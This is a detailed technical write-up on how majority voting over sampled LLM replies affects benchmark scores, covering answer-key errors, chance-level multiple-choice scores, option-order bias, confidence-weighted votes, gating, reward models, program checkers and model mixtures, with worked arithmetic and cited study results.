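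Loo is right that each additional point takes more samples on a nearly solved benchmark, since most of the extra samples confirm answers that were already correct. But the gain is small mainly because the score has little room to rise. On AIME, where the reasoning models in Althoubi's study were still well short of a perfect score, majority voting over eight samples raised their accuracy by 9.2 points on average, compared with 4.7 points for the non-reasoning models.

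### Wrong and ambiguous answer keys

Some of the points a model still lacks may be impossible to gain because the benchmark has errors. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes wrong answer keys, ambiguous questions with more than one valid answer, and grading faults, where software rejects a correct answer because of its format.

An error in the answer key can reverse the effect of voting. Suppose the correct answer to a question is C but the key lists B, and a model answers C 90% of the time and B 10%. A single answer scores 0.10 on average. A majority vote over five answers scores less than 0.01, because voting selects C more often and the key marks C wrong.

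On an ambiguous question, the result can depend on which valid answer the key lists. If a model gives one valid answer 55% of the time and another 45%, a majority vote over unlimited samples scores 1 if the key lists the first answer and 0 if it lists the second. A vote over five samples returns the more common answer only 59% of the time, so the score also varies from run to run. A grader that wrongly rejects an answer format has the same effect as a wrong key if the model uses that format every time.

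Bad questions could account for a large part of what the best models still miss on GPQA Diamond. The experts who checked the set for *FindTheFlaws* (2025) disagreed with the original question writers on seven of the 198 questions and marked them as unreliable. GPT-6 Astra, which scored 96.3%, also missed about seven questions. They may not be the same seven, but if they were, the model would have almost no room for real improvement on this benchmark.

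In a post on an NYU website, one of GPQA's authors estimates that between 74% and 100% of the Diamond set's questions are objectively correct, with the true share probably near the top of that range. The lower figure is how often experts agreed with the question writers across the full collection, after allowing for mistakes the experts admitted. The Diamond set keeps only questions that both experts answered correctly, or that one answered correctly while the other made a clear mistake. An expert can still choose the keyed answer for the wrong reason, so this filter does not guarantee that every key is right.

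The same post points out that a model can score higher than the share of sound questions. Some mistakes are predictable, such as a common misconception or an obvious typing error, and a model can learn to give the answer the writer intended. A model that scores above that share may be getting better at anticipating question writers' mistakes rather than at science.

Wrong answer keys also affect the headroom-normalised gain, which Althoubi calculates by dividing the gain by the distance to 100%. If five of the 500 keys in MATH-500 were wrong and every model missed those questions, the highest attainable score would be 99%. The average gains would then be about 0.33 of the headroom for reasoning models and 0.28 for the others, instead of equal. A few wrong keys distort the comparison more when a model's score is closer to the top.

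When all of a model's samples agree on an answer that is marked wrong, voting alone cannot show whether the model or the answer key is incorrect. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), which uses a statistical method from educational testing, found six suspicious items among 165 GPQA Diamond questions. On these, weaker models answered almost at random, while stronger ones settled on the same option that the key marks wrong. An incorrect key could explain this pattern, but so could the plausible wrong options that GPQA's writers deliberately included.

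Checking the questions that almost every model misses is a practical way to find wrong answer keys. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared models on statistics exams and manually reviewed each multiple-choice question that at most one model got right. The review found two wrong keys in a 28-question high school exam. Other reviewed questions were difficult, or relied on images or other questions that the model could not see.

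*From Small to Large* (2026) applied a similar check to medical questions. Claude Opus 5.5 judged each answer key without seeing the answers of the 12 models under test, and a second reviewer tried to defend every key it questioned. On 94 questions, all 12 models missed the keyed answer and at least eight chose the same alternative. The audit found problems with 59 of those keys (63%). It found problems with only 13% of the 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed with each other, and most of those questions were ambiguous rather than wrongly keyed. Agreement on an answer other than the key was therefore a much stronger sign of a problem than disagreement between models. But the auditor is also a language model and may make the same mistakes as the models under test, so clinicians still need to review the flagged questions.

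## Multiple-choice scores near random guessing

Majority voting can also fail to raise a score that is near random guessing, as happened with UL2-20B on Coinflip. Random guessing on a question with m options is right 1/m of the time. This chance baseline is 50% on Coinflip, 25% on GPQA Diamond and 20% on AQuA.

Voting cannot improve on blind guessing. Suppose a model picks each of m options with probability 1/m in every reply. It favors no option, so each is equally likely to win the vote. If the evaluator breaks ties at random, exactly one option wins, so the correct option wins with probability 1/m for any k.

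Voting can leave accuracy at chance even when a model's guesses favour one option. Suppose a model picks one of four options 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, but its preference is unrelated to which option is correct. The favourite is then correct on a quarter of the questions, so a single answer scores 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.25. A large vote returns the favourite almost every time, which makes the answers more consistent, but it still scores 0.25.

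### Three models with the same score

Scores near the random-guessing baseline are often slightly above it, and the excess can have different causes. For example, three hypothetical models that answer each four-option question once could all score 32.5%, against a baseline of 25%, for different reasons.

The guessing model answers a fixed 10% of the questions correctly every time and picks at random on the rest, so it scores 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.25 = 0.325. The favourite-letter model also answers a fixed 10% correctly, but it answers C to everything else. If C is correct on a quarter of those remaining questions, it scores 0.325 too. On every question, the slight-preference model gives the correct option with probability 0.325 and each wrong option with probability 0.225.

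| Votes | Guessing | Favourite letter | Slight preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.5% | 32.5% | 32.5% |
| 3 | 32.5% | 32.5% | 34.7% |
| 5 | 32.5% | 32.5% | 37.8% |
| 64 | 32.5% | 32.5% | about 72% |
| 216 | 32.5% | 32.5% | about 94% |
| Limit | 32.5% | 32.5% | 100% |

The slight-preference model improves slowly because the correct option's lead is small. If each reply scores +1 for the correct option, −1 for one particular wrong option and 0 for any other, as in the derivation of Hoeffding's bound, the average score is 0.10 and the variance is 0.325 + 0.225 − 0.10² = 0.54. After k replies, the correct option leads that wrong option by 0.10k votes on average, with a standard deviation of √(0.54k). The average lead equals two standard deviations when k = 4 × 0.54/0.10² = 216. With 216 replies, the correct option gets more votes than any given wrong option about 98% of the time, and more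 than each of the three wrong options about 94% of the time.

A single-answer score of 32.5% is not enough to tell which kind of model produced it, and a majority vote over a few samples may not help much. On a benchmark of 198 questions, the difference between 32.5% and 37.8% is about ten questions, which could be chance.

Agreement between replies identifies only the favourite-letter model, which always repeats its answer to a given question although it knows just 10% of the answers. With 64 replies, the leading option gets roughly a third of the votes when the guessing model guesses, and about the same when the slight-preference model answers. On such questions, those two models differ in how often the leading option is correct.

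### Small models on GPQA Diamond

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, sampled two small models 64 times on each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions at a temperature of 0.7. Voting raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 34.2% to 36.9% and Llama-3-8B's from 27.3% to 31.3%. The correct answers were almost evenly divided among the four letters, so always choosing the same letter would have scored between 23.7% and 26.3%.

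Both models have strong preferences on some questions, and many of those preferences are wrong. Qwen's success rate was at most 5% or at least 95% on 45 questions, and Llama's was that extreme on 37. Even guessing would put nearly every question's success rate near 25%. Neither model resembles the slight-preference model, which would have reached about 72% by 64 votes.

Bahuguna's main result is that voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. These figures are correct, but they follow almost automatically from the low scores. When the most common of the 64 answers is wrong, the vote scores zero on that question, so voting lowers accuracy if any of the 64 answers was right. The vote was wrong on about 63% of the questions for Qwen and 69% for Llama. Excluding the few questions where none of the 64 answers was right leaves the reported 56.6% and 65.7%.

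A model that guessed blindly would look even worse. Its 64 random picks would almost certainly include the correct option, but one option usually gets the most votes by chance, and on about 75% of the questions it would be a wrong one. Voting would therefore lower accuracy by around 25 points on each of those questions and raise it by around 75 points on each of the others, leaving the expected score at 25%.

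The size of the changes matters more than the number of questions on which voting lowers the score. Bahuguna reports that if an oracle chose the better of a single answer and a 64-sample vote on each question, Qwen would score 46.2% and Llama 41.0%. These scores imply that the gains from voting add 12.0 points to Qwen's benchmark score and the losses take away 9.3, while for Llama the gains add 13.7 and the losses take away 9.7. Qwen lost about 16 points on each question that got worse, while the questions that improved, at most 86 of them, rose by at least 27 points on average. An evaluator who can't tell in advance which questions will get worse is slightly better off voting on all of them, and two rules that Bahuguna tried for deciding when to vote did no better than voting on every question.

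The net gains may be due to chance. If every losing question lost the average amount and every other question gained the average amount, the standard error of the net gain would be about 1.6 points for Qwen and 1.8 for Llama. The true errors are larger because changes on individual questions ranged from a loss of 47 points to a gain of 70. Qwen's gain of 2.7 points is therefore less than two standard errors from zero, and Llama's gain of 4.0 is at most slightly more than two. Tie-breaking also matters when gains are this small. Across 5,000 runs of random tie-breaking, Qwen's voted score ranged from 36.2% to 38.3%.

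Qwen's and Llama's gains also came from different questions. Bahuguna used 47 questions to form hypotheses and the other 151 to test them. On the 151, Qwen scored 31.8% with both one answer and 64. Its whole gain therefore came from the 47 easier questions, on which it started at about 42%. Llama rose from 25.2% to 30.5% on the 151, so a score at the chance baseline does not rule out a gain.

Smaller models give equally mixed results. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) sampled 32 replies per question from several models before training them further. On GPQA Diamond, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 21.4% with one answer, 20.7% with 16 votes and 20.2% with 32. Voting lowered its score by one or two questions, to 41 and 40 correct answers out of 198. Blind guessing would average 49.5 correct answers, with a standard deviation of about six, so the model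 did no better than chance.

The model's coverage was far higher, with at least one of the 32 replies correct on 94.4% of the questions. Blind guessing would reach 99.99%, since the chance of missing a four-option question 32 times in a row is 0.75³². Coverage with many samples is therefore almost useless for measuring a model's knowledge on four-option questions. The model fell below the guessing rate because it never chose the correct option on about 11 questions.

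Yet Llama-3.2-3B, with a similar single-answer score of 23.0%, rose to 33.8% with either 16 or 32 votes. That is 67 correct answers, nearly three standard deviations above guessing. In 2022, LaMDA-137B also rose from below the 20% guessing baseline on AQuA to above it.

Part of such a jump may come from unreadable replies, which Ba and colleagues count as wrong in the single-answer score but leave out of the vote. If a fifth of Llama's replies were unreadable, for example, its accuracy on the rest would be 28.8%, not 23.0%. A score below chance is often a sign of this problem, because a model that always picks an option can score that low only by systematically preferring wrong ones.

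### Agreement on wrong answers

Near the chance baseline, agreement among a model's samples can be almost worthless as a sign that the answer is right, though people often treat it as one. On 35 of Bahuguna's questions, at least 75% of Llama-3-8B's samples agreed, but the most common answer was right on only ten of them, or 28.6%. Qwen2.5-7B's samples agreed that much on 59 questions, and its most common answer was right on 52.5% of them.

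High agreement can also be misleading when scores are well above random guessing. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 replies that 53 people on a graduate course collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. Each person wrote their own prompts and drew 50 replies per question at a temperature of 1, and most questions went to more than one person. The table gives the GPQA Diamond results for prompts that did not ask for step-by-step reasoning. The GPT-4.1 mini results come from its comparison with the full GPT-4.1.

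| Model | Average agreement | Vote correct | At least 80% agreement | Wrong among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 76% | 40% | 50% of results | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 52% | 62% of results | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 48% | 77% of results | 48% |

The largest model was the most consistent but not the most accurate. When at least 80% of its samples agreed, the answer they agreed on was wrong almost half the time. On 28% of the questions, it was confidently wrong for everyone who ran them, so these errors don't depend on one person's prompt.

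Across all the models and both benchmarks, Ding found a positive but modest rank correlation between agreement and a correct vote, ranging from 0.20 to 0.59. Agreement was least informative for GPT-4.1 on GPQA. Asking GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step lowered the share of high-agreement answers that were wrong from 39% to 28%.

The students did not record which version of each model they used, so Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with a fixed prompt and known versions. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini both scored 48%, but GPT-4.1's average agreement was higher, at 89% against 82%. A smaller test of Claude models had similar results. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the 48 questions and was wrong on 36% of those. Some of these errors may be mistakes in the answer key, since all the models Ding compared chose D on one question where the key lists B.

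Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, used Ding's data to find out how much of this agreement comes from a fixed preference on each question. Their method works as follows:

1. Choose a question that the model answered in at least two separate runs of 50 replies, and set aside a run in which the vote was wrong.
2. Use the other runs to estimate how often the model gives the correct answer and each of the wrong ones.
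3. Simulate many votes by drawing replies independently with those probabilities, and keep the votes that come out wrong.
4. Divide the average agreement in the simulated votes by the average agreement in the real ones.

A ratio of 1 means a fixed preference and independent draws explain all of the agreement. For GPT-4.1 on GPQA Diamond, the ratio was 0.92. When its vote was wrong, about 87% of the samples agreed on average, compared with about 79% in the simulation. If its wrong replies had been spread evenly over the three wrong options, agreement would have been below 40%. So most of the agreement comes from the model choosing one wrong option per question more often than the other two.

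The ratio ranged from 0.81 to 0.93 across the models on GPQA and from 0.59 to 0.78 on AIME. The remaining gap could mean that samples within a run influence each other, or that the model's preferences shifted between runs because the runs used different people's prompts. When Zhang and colleagues let preferences vary between runs, the simulation produced more than enough agreement on AIME to account for the gap. They then sampled five open models with one fixed prompt per benchmark, and the ratio was close to 1 in all ten combinations of model and benchmark. This fits Bay and Yearick's finding that replies drawn under fixed settings are almost independent of each other for a given question.

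### When the answer depends on option order

A model may pick an option more often because of its position rather than its content. If the evaluator always presents the options in the same order, majority voting strengthens this bias.

Suppose a model answering four-option questions gives the correct answer in 45% of its replies and picks whichever option comes first in the other 55%. If the correct answer is equally likely to be in any position, a single reply scores 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.25 = 0.5875 on average. A large vote with the options in a fixed order scores only 25%, because the first option wins on every question. Shuffling the options before each reply leaves the average single-reply score unchanged but raises the large vote's score to 100%. This is because the correct answer now has probability 0.5875 on every question, while each wrong answer has about 0.14.

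Shuffling helps this model because it has some information about the correct answers that its position preference was masking. It would not raise the score of the favourite-letter model, whose replies to questions outside the 10% it can answer contain no such information. Shuffling would turn those replies into random guesses. The score would stay at 32.5%, but the replies would no longer agree enough to suggest that the model can answer those questions.

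Ding tested the effect of option order on 48 GPQA Diamond questions, with 50 replies in the original order and in each of two random orders. Shuffling the options lowered majority-vote accuracy from 50% to 29% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 46% to 39% for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 mini chose the same answer text in all three orders on only 35% of the questions. Both models picked D about 15% of the time, whatever it contained, compared with the 25% expected from an even spread.

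The fall to 29% is hard to interpret. The test is small, and the 95% confidence intervals for GPT-4.1 mini overlap, at 35% to 65% before shuffling and 19% to 41% after. The model's avoidance of D doesn't explain the fall, because each letter was correct on 12 of the 48 questions in the original order, so a preference for certain letters should lower the score about as much before shuffling as after. The model may have seen some of the questions in their original order during training, or the fall may be partly chance. The changes in which answer text the model chose are better evidence that order matters, though some of them would also occur if the model answered the questions again in the same order.

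Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, separated the effect of reordering from randomness between replies. They gave six current language models 1,700 questions from SuperGPQA and a set of law exams, eight times in the original order and once in each of eight orders. The share of questions on which the chosen answer changed was only 2.1 to 7.2 percentage points higher with reordering than with repetition. For these models, most of the variation was ordinary randomness between replies.

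Voting over the eight orders of the answer options raised accuracy by 0.46 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 5.63 for GLM-5.3-Flash, with the other four models in between. When a model chose the same content in all eight orders, it was still wrong 18% to 22% of the time. Such a model isn't simply choosing by position, but it can still prefer the content of a wrong option.

The order of the options mattered much more for another kind of system in the same study. Jev, a commercial model, assigns probabilities directly to the options it receives, and several groups have built open models that work in a similar way. On GPQA Diamond, 12 of these open models gave identical answers in all eight repetitions of the original order. When Song and colleagues reordered the options, the same models missed, at least once, between 24% and 67% of the questions they had initially answered correctly. Voting over the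 eight identical requests would have left their scores unchanged and would not have revealed this sensitivity to order.

### Open-ended questions

Voting can raise a low score more on open-ended questions than on multiple-choice ones. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so blind guessing scores about 0.1%, and a model that is right 10% of the time does far better than chance.

Having only a few options also sets a minimum probability for the most common answer. With four options, at least one must have a probability of 25% or more. If the correct option has less than that, it can't be the most common answer, and a large enough vote will get the question wrong. An open-ended question has no such minimum. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 10% and 90 wrong answers have 1% each. The correct answer is then ten times as likely as any other, and by the sharper bound used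 earlier for δ, a vote over 150 replies returns it at least 93% of the time. On a four-option question where the model has the same 10% chance of being right, almost every such vote would be wrong.

The table compares GPT-4.1's single-sample accuracies from Zhang and colleagues with the share of runs in which the vote over 50 replies was correct.

| Model | GPQA, one answer | GPQA, vote | AIME, one answer | AIME, vote |
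|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 38.5% | 40.2% | 16.3% | 22.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.2% | 51.6% | 26.0% | 30.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, asked to reason | 55.0% | 58.1% | 37.5% | 44.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.4% | 48.0% | 12.3% | 16.7% |

Every row starts lower on AIME than on GPQA but gains more from voting. The gains are 4.4 to 6.7 points on AIME and 0.6 to 3.1 on GPQA. Fifty replies to an AIME problem contained about 9 to 20 different answers on average, depending on the model, so wrong votes could be split among many more answers than on GPQA. The benchmarks also differ in subject and difficulty, so the number of possible answers may not explain the whole difference in gains.

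The contrast is larger for the small models that Ba and colleagues tested on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which gained nothing on GPQA Diamond, rose from 7.5% with one answer to 21.7% with 16 votes and 27.0% with 32. Llama-3.2-3B rose from 7.7% with one answer to 45.7% with 32 votes. Unreadable replies may again explain part of these gains, but they could explain all of a roughly fourfold or sixfold increase only if most replies were unreadable.

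GPT-4.1's average agreement on AIME was only 46%, about half its level on GPQA. Even with errors this scattered, its majority vote was wrong on 83% of its AIME runs.

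## Whether another selection rule does better than the vote

A model can produce the correct answer in some of its responses even when the majority vote is wrong. In Ma and Zhang's test, this happened in 43% of the wrong votes, each taken over 16 responses. A rule that always picked the correct answer when it was present would raise accuracy from 78.4% to 87.7%, the most that any rule choosing only among those responses could reach.

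A selection rule needs information beyond the vote counts to do better than the majority vote. If one answer has nine votes and another has four, the counts give no reason to choose the answer with four. The additional information could be the model's confidence, the text of its reasoning, the result of a computation or another model's assessment.

Whatever information a selection rule uses, it will correct some wrong votes and replace some right ones with wrong answers. If it corrects R votes and spoils D among N questions, accuracy changes by (R − D)/N. Suppose the vote is right on 80 questions out of 100, and a rule overturns 5% of those right answers. It must then correct more than four of the other 20 to raise accuracy. By Ma and Zhang's figure, only about nine of those 20 have a correct answer among the sampled ones.

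### Weighting votes by confidence

A confidence-weighted vote adds up a weight for each reply instead of counting every reply as one. The weight might come from the reply's token probabilities, its length, or the model's own estimate of how likely the reply is to be right. If a wrong answer has five votes and the correct one has three, the correct answer wins only if its replies have, on average, more than 5/3 times the weight of the wrong answer's replies.

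Althoubi tested seven such methods on eight open models and five benchmarks, with eight replies per question. Six methods each used a single signal, and the seventh used a learned combination of all six. None of the 280 comparisons with the plain vote showed a significant improvement after correction for multiple tests. Without the correction, five reached the 5% threshold, fewer than the 14 or so expected by chance.

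The weighted and plain votes agreed in 98.5% of cases. When they disagreed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. Its average gain was 0.15 points on MATH-500 and 0.61 on 90 AIME problems, which is less than one question on either benchmark. There were too few disagreements for the individual tests to detect a small benefit, but a large one is unlikely for these models at eight votes. Althoubi did not test methods that discard low-confidence replies.

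Reply length was one of the six signals, which is another reason for caution about the gains reported for length conditioning.

A signal can help distinguish correct replies from incorrect ones across a benchmark and still be useless for weighting votes on a single question. Bahuguna measured the odds Qwen2.5-7B assigned to the option letter it gave over the next most probable letter, using 64 replies to each GPQA Diamond question. Across the whole benchmark, the odds were above about 22,000 to one for 82.0% of correct replies and 76.2% of incorrect ones. But a weighted vote compares replies to the same question. On the 186 questions with both correct and incorrect replies, the difference between the two groups was −1.4 points, with a confidence interval from −5.0 to 2.1.

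Most of the useful signal therefore seems to reflect which questions are easy. Even in replies that disagreed with the majority, the model typically gave odds of at least 780 million to one in favor of the letter it chose. Its reasoning has probably settled the choice by the time it writes the letter, so the letter's probability cannot show whether that reasoning was sound.

A signal that helps in one setting can also mislead in another. In Althoubi's learned combination, a high probability for the final answer counted in favour of a reply from Qwen3-8B with reasoning off, and against it with reasoning on. An evaluator who fitted the weights in one setting and used them in the other would favour the worse replies.

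### Deciding when to vote

Another approach keeps the votes equal but uses a rule, called a gate, to decide which questions get a full vote. Voting lowers accuracy on questions whose most common answer is wrong, so a gate that recognised those questions could use fewer replies on them.

Bahuguna tested two gates on GPQA Diamond. The agreement gate draws eight replies and returns their most common answer if at least 75% of them agree. Otherwise it takes a vote of 64. The entropy gate draws four replies and returns their most common answer if the model's average uncertainty per token is low. Otherwise it also takes a vote of 64.

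The agreement gate scored 36.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 31.2% for Llama-3-8B, compared with 36.9% and 31.3% for voting on everything. None of 22 settings did meaningfully better. Bahuguna tested the entropy gate on 151 of the questions, the same ones used to choose its threshold. Even so, the gate scored 31.8% for Qwen and 30.6% for Llama, compared with 31.8% and 30.5% for a full vote.

The entropy gate is flawed because only one of the roughly 600 tokens in an average reply was the answer, so the entropy average mostly measured how predictable the prose was. Bahuguna does not explain why the agreement gate failed, but the gate's design accounts for much of the failure. An answer with six of the first eight votes will usually win a vote of 64 as well, so the gate stops early mainly on questions where stopping doesn't change the result, and it takes the full vote on the rest.

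A more basic limit is that a gate also can't pick out the correct reply. If the correct answer has probability 0.2 and a wrong one has 0.6, the best a gate can do is return a single reply, which is right 20% of the time. Bahuguna estimates that choosing the vote size perfectly would still gain 10 to 12 points over a single answer for Qwen, so better gates could raise scores, but the test covers only two small models.

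Agreement is more useful for saving samples. Bahuguna's gate needed only 63% to 71% as many replies as the full vote for almost the same score. Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026), in *Best-of-∞*, developed a more careful stopping rule. After each reply, it estimates the probability P that the leading answer is the model's true mode and computes

E = s · P / (1 − P),

where s is the number of different answers so far. Sampling stops when E reaches a chosen threshold or the budget runs out. With the settings in the paper, E is about 14 after one reply, 37 after two identical answers and 89 after three, while a split of two to one gives only about 4. With a threshold of 50, sampling would therefore stop after three identical answers but continue after the split.

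For GPT-OSS-20B on MATH-500, this adaptive vote needed an average of three replies to match a fixed vote of 10, and about ten to match a fixed vote of 100. It saved proportionally fewer tokens than replies, because the questions where it stopped early also had shorter replies. As the threshold and budget grow, the rule settles on the same answers as an unlimited plain vote, so it reaches the modal ceiling with fewer replies but does not raise it.

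### Passing votes between similar replies

Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, use the text of the reasoning as well as the answers. Their method, delegation, works as follows:

1. Split 128 replies into 16 groups of eight. Each group backs its own most common answer.
2. Let each group keep part of its vote for that answer. The more its eight replies agree, the more it keeps.
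3. Pass the rest to other groups, with more going to those whose reasoning is similar in wording and content.
4. Repeat until all of the weight has reached an answer.

A minority can win this way if the majority's groups are unsure of their answer and their reasoning resembles the minority's. Suppose a groups back answer A, a smaller number b back answer B, and n = a + b. Let c be the fraction of its vote that a group on one side keeps, λ the fraction of the passed-on weight that crosses to the other side, and r = (1 − c)/c. If all the groups on each side behave alike, B wins when

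n · (r_A · λ_A − r_B · λ_B) > a − b.

On one philosophy question, ten groups backed a wrong answer and six backed the correct one. The majority's groups kept 29% of their votes on average and sent 53% of the rest to the other side, while the minority's kept 33% and sent 48%. The left side of the formula comes to 5.4, which is more than the margin of four, so the formula predicts that delegation will return the correct answer, and it did. The formula predicted the outcome on 96.5% of the less one-sided questions that one of the two leading answers won.

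The condition does not depend on which answer is correct. On one engineering question, the groups split seven to seven between the correct answer and a wrong one, and delegation selected the wrong one because that side was more consistent. Like the plain vote, this rule fails when the model is confidently wrong.

On 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions, delegation scored 42.2% with Qwen3-1.7B, against 40.7% for the vote. It corrected 366 of the vote's wrong answers and changed 185 right answers to wrong ones, a difference far too large to be chance. But the baseline was weak, because the vote was among the 16 group winners instead of all 128 replies, and Sakai and colleagues counted every tie as wrong. One of their examples of a corrected answer is an 8–8 tie, which random tie-breaking would get right half the time. If the correct answer was in a two-way tie on about 3% of the questions, random tie-breaking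 would eliminate the gain. The result shows that reasoning text can help choose between answers with similar vote counts, but not that delegation beats an ordinary maj@128.

### Reward models and judges

A reward model is a separate model trained to score replies. Best-of-N, the usual way to use one, returns the reply with the highest score, regardless of how often its answer appears. A language model can also act as a judge, reading the candidates and selecting the best one. Either method can in principle select a correct answer that appears only once, but it can also select a wrong answer that looks convincing.

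Komiyama and colleagues compared these rules on the same sets of five replies. The table gives average accuracy on AIME 2025. The judge was the model that wrote the replies, and it received the last 5,000 characters of each reply's reasoning.

| Rule | GPT-OSS-20B | Phi-4-reasoning | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random reply | 76.3% | 64.0% | 86.0% |
| Model's own confidence | 75.8% | 63.1% | 87.5% |
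| Reward model (Skywork, 8B) | 80.0% | 70.6% | 89.4% |
| Judge reading all five | 81.3% | 72.9% | 88.1% |
| Majority vote | 85.4% | 76.7% | 88.8% |
| Correct answer whenever present | 91.0% | 85.0% | 92.7% |

For the two weaker models, the vote was clearly better than the reward model or the judge. For Qwen3-30B, the reward model was 0.6 points ahead, well within the margin of error. Across the paper's eight combinations of model and benchmark, the vote scored highest in five and was at most 0.6 points behind in the other three.

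A stronger judge may do better than the vote. In one of Ma and Zhang's additional tests, the much larger gpt-oss-120b chose among the five leading answers of an 8-billion-parameter model. This raised accuracy by 4.9 points on the test questions but lowered it by 1.1 points on another set. A judge that strong may solve the problem itself, in which case the gain comes mostly from its own ability and not from the sampled answers.

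Best-of-N also has a weakness with large samples. A reward model can be accurate on average and still give a rare wrong answer a very high score, because an answer that makes up 0.2% of replies hardly affects the model's average error. The more replies the evaluator draws, the more likely such an answer is to appear and win.

*Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025) combines the counts with the scores to prevent this. Its rule discards every answer whose share of the replies is below a threshold, then returns the remaining answer with the highest average score. It can therefore return an answer that came second or third in the vote, but not one that appears in too few replies.

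Multiplying votes by scores can still pick a wrong answer, even when the scores are exactly right. Suppose the correct answer has probability 0.05 and a score of 1, and a wrong answer has probability 0.20 and a score of 0.5. The wrong answer wins by 0.10 to 0.05. Best-of-Majority returns the correct answer as long as the threshold is below 0.05 and the sample is large enough.

Di and colleagues prove a guarantee for the rule, but its conditions are demanding. The threshold should be 3p/4, where p is the correct answer's probability, which the evaluator does not know. When the correct answer is rarer, the rule needs more samples, roughly in proportion to 1/p. It also needs a better reward model, because the part of the error bound that comes from the reward model's average error grows as 1/√p.

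The measured gain over the vote is small. With 500 replies from Qwen3-4B to each MATH-500 question, the plain vote scored 86.4%, best-of-N scored 83.6%, and Best-of-Majority scored between 86.0% and 87.4%, depending on the threshold. The best result is five questions above the vote, and it comes from comparing five thresholds on the test questions. On AIME 2024, Best-of-Majority also beat both other rules with at least 200 replies per question.

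### Checkers and executed programs

An exact checker, such as a formal proof verifier or a complete set of tests for a program, avoids these errors of judgement. It finds a correct answer whenever the samples contain one, so accuracy equals coverage. But few benchmarks have an exact checker, and an incomplete set of tests can pass a wrong program.

For mathematics questions, Ma and Zhang tried a partial substitute. They had the model write eight programs to compute the answer, ran them, and replaced the majority answer if enough of the programs agreed on a different one. They compared this with eight more reasoning attempts by the same model and with eight attempts by a different model, the helper. All three methods can produce answers that are not among the original 16 responses, so those responses no longer limit the gain.

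The table gives the average change in accuracy in percentage points. The helper columns average three pairs of models each.

| Attempts that must agree | Same model, reasoning | Same model, programs | More accurate helper | Less accurate helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 8 | +0.74 | +2.15 | +8.59 | −1.19 |
| 6 of 8 | +0.15 | +2.59 | +5.03 | −0.67 |
| 7 of 8 | 0 | +2.52 | +3.19 | +0.22 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | +1.70 | +0.30 | +0.52 |

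More reasoning by the same model changed almost nothing. In about 60% of the cases where the vote was wrong, fewer than five of the eight new attempts agreed on any answer. In about 31%, at least five repeated the same wrong answer. One would expect this from eight more draws from the same answer distribution.

Programs did better. When five of the eight had to agree, they corrected 2.81 wrong answers per 100 cases and made 0.67 right answers wrong. When six had to agree, they corrected 2.59 and made no right answers wrong. Running the code seems to matter. In a separate test with gpt-oss-20b, executing the programs gained 3.3 points, while asking the model to predict their output changed no answers. But the gain came from only five questions. A program can also run without errors and still solve the wrong problem. In 29% of the cases where the vote was wrong, fewer than five of the eight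 programs gave a usable answer.

Requiring more agreement made changes rarer but did not reliably improve them. With more accurate helpers, 84% of the changes were rescues when seven attempts had to agree, compared with 54% when all eight did. The 54% figure covers just five questions, too few to show that requiring unanimity is harmful.

### Votes across different models

The largest gains in the table come from using a more accurate helper, and they mostly reflect the helper's own ability. With Qwen3-30B as helper and five attempts required to agree, the weakest model's score rose from 69.6% to 83.6%. A plain vote over the same eight helper attempts scored 84.0%, so the weaker model's 16 responses added nothing. The best combination, gpt-oss-20b with Qwen3-30B as helper, scored 1.8 points above Qwen3-30B alone, and the confidence interval for that difference included zero.

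Combining models can raise the modal ceiling if their mistakes differ. Komiyama and colleagues pick a model at random for each reply, using fixed probabilities as weights. With unlimited samples, the vote returns the answer with the highest weighted average probability. On AIME 2025, the ceiling is 90.0% for GPT-OSS-20B alone and 83.3% for Phi-4-reasoning alone. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the pair reaches 93.3%.

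The whole gain comes from one question out of 30. GPT-OSS-20B gave the correct answer, 240, in 16% of its replies but gave 188 more often. Phi-4-reasoning gave 240 in 30% of its replies, more than any other answer. The mixture gives 240 a probability of about 0.2, enough to make it the most likely answer. Phi-4-reasoning's weight of 0.3 was too small for its mistakes to make the mixture wrong on the other questions.

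Finding such weights requires an answer key. For each question, Komiyama and colleagues work out which weights make the correct answer win, then choose the weights that do so for the most questions. Testing the weights on the same questions overstates how well they work. Combining models that make the same mistakes gains nothing, and weak models can lower a group's score, as in the Colombian law test, where a vote among 15 models scored below the best single model.

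A fairer test is to set the weights on one exam and use them on another. Komiyama and colleagues did this for 165 three-model combinations, setting the weights on AIME 2024 and scoring the combinations on AIME 2025. The combination matched or beat its best single model in 106 cases and did worse in 59.

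## What a voted score shows about a model's capability

Voting raises a score without changing the model. Whether the higher score is a better measure depends on the purpose of the test. A company choosing a chatbot wants to know how often its customers will get a right answer, while an evaluator checking whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon wants to know what a determined user could get from it.

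The weapons evaluator depends on elicitation, the steps an evaluator takes to make the score reflect what the model can do. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists several: better prompts, access to tools, software that guides the model through repeated revisions, several copies of the model that criticise each other, and generating many responses and choosing the best. According to the same page, research has found that such techniques can improve performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would.

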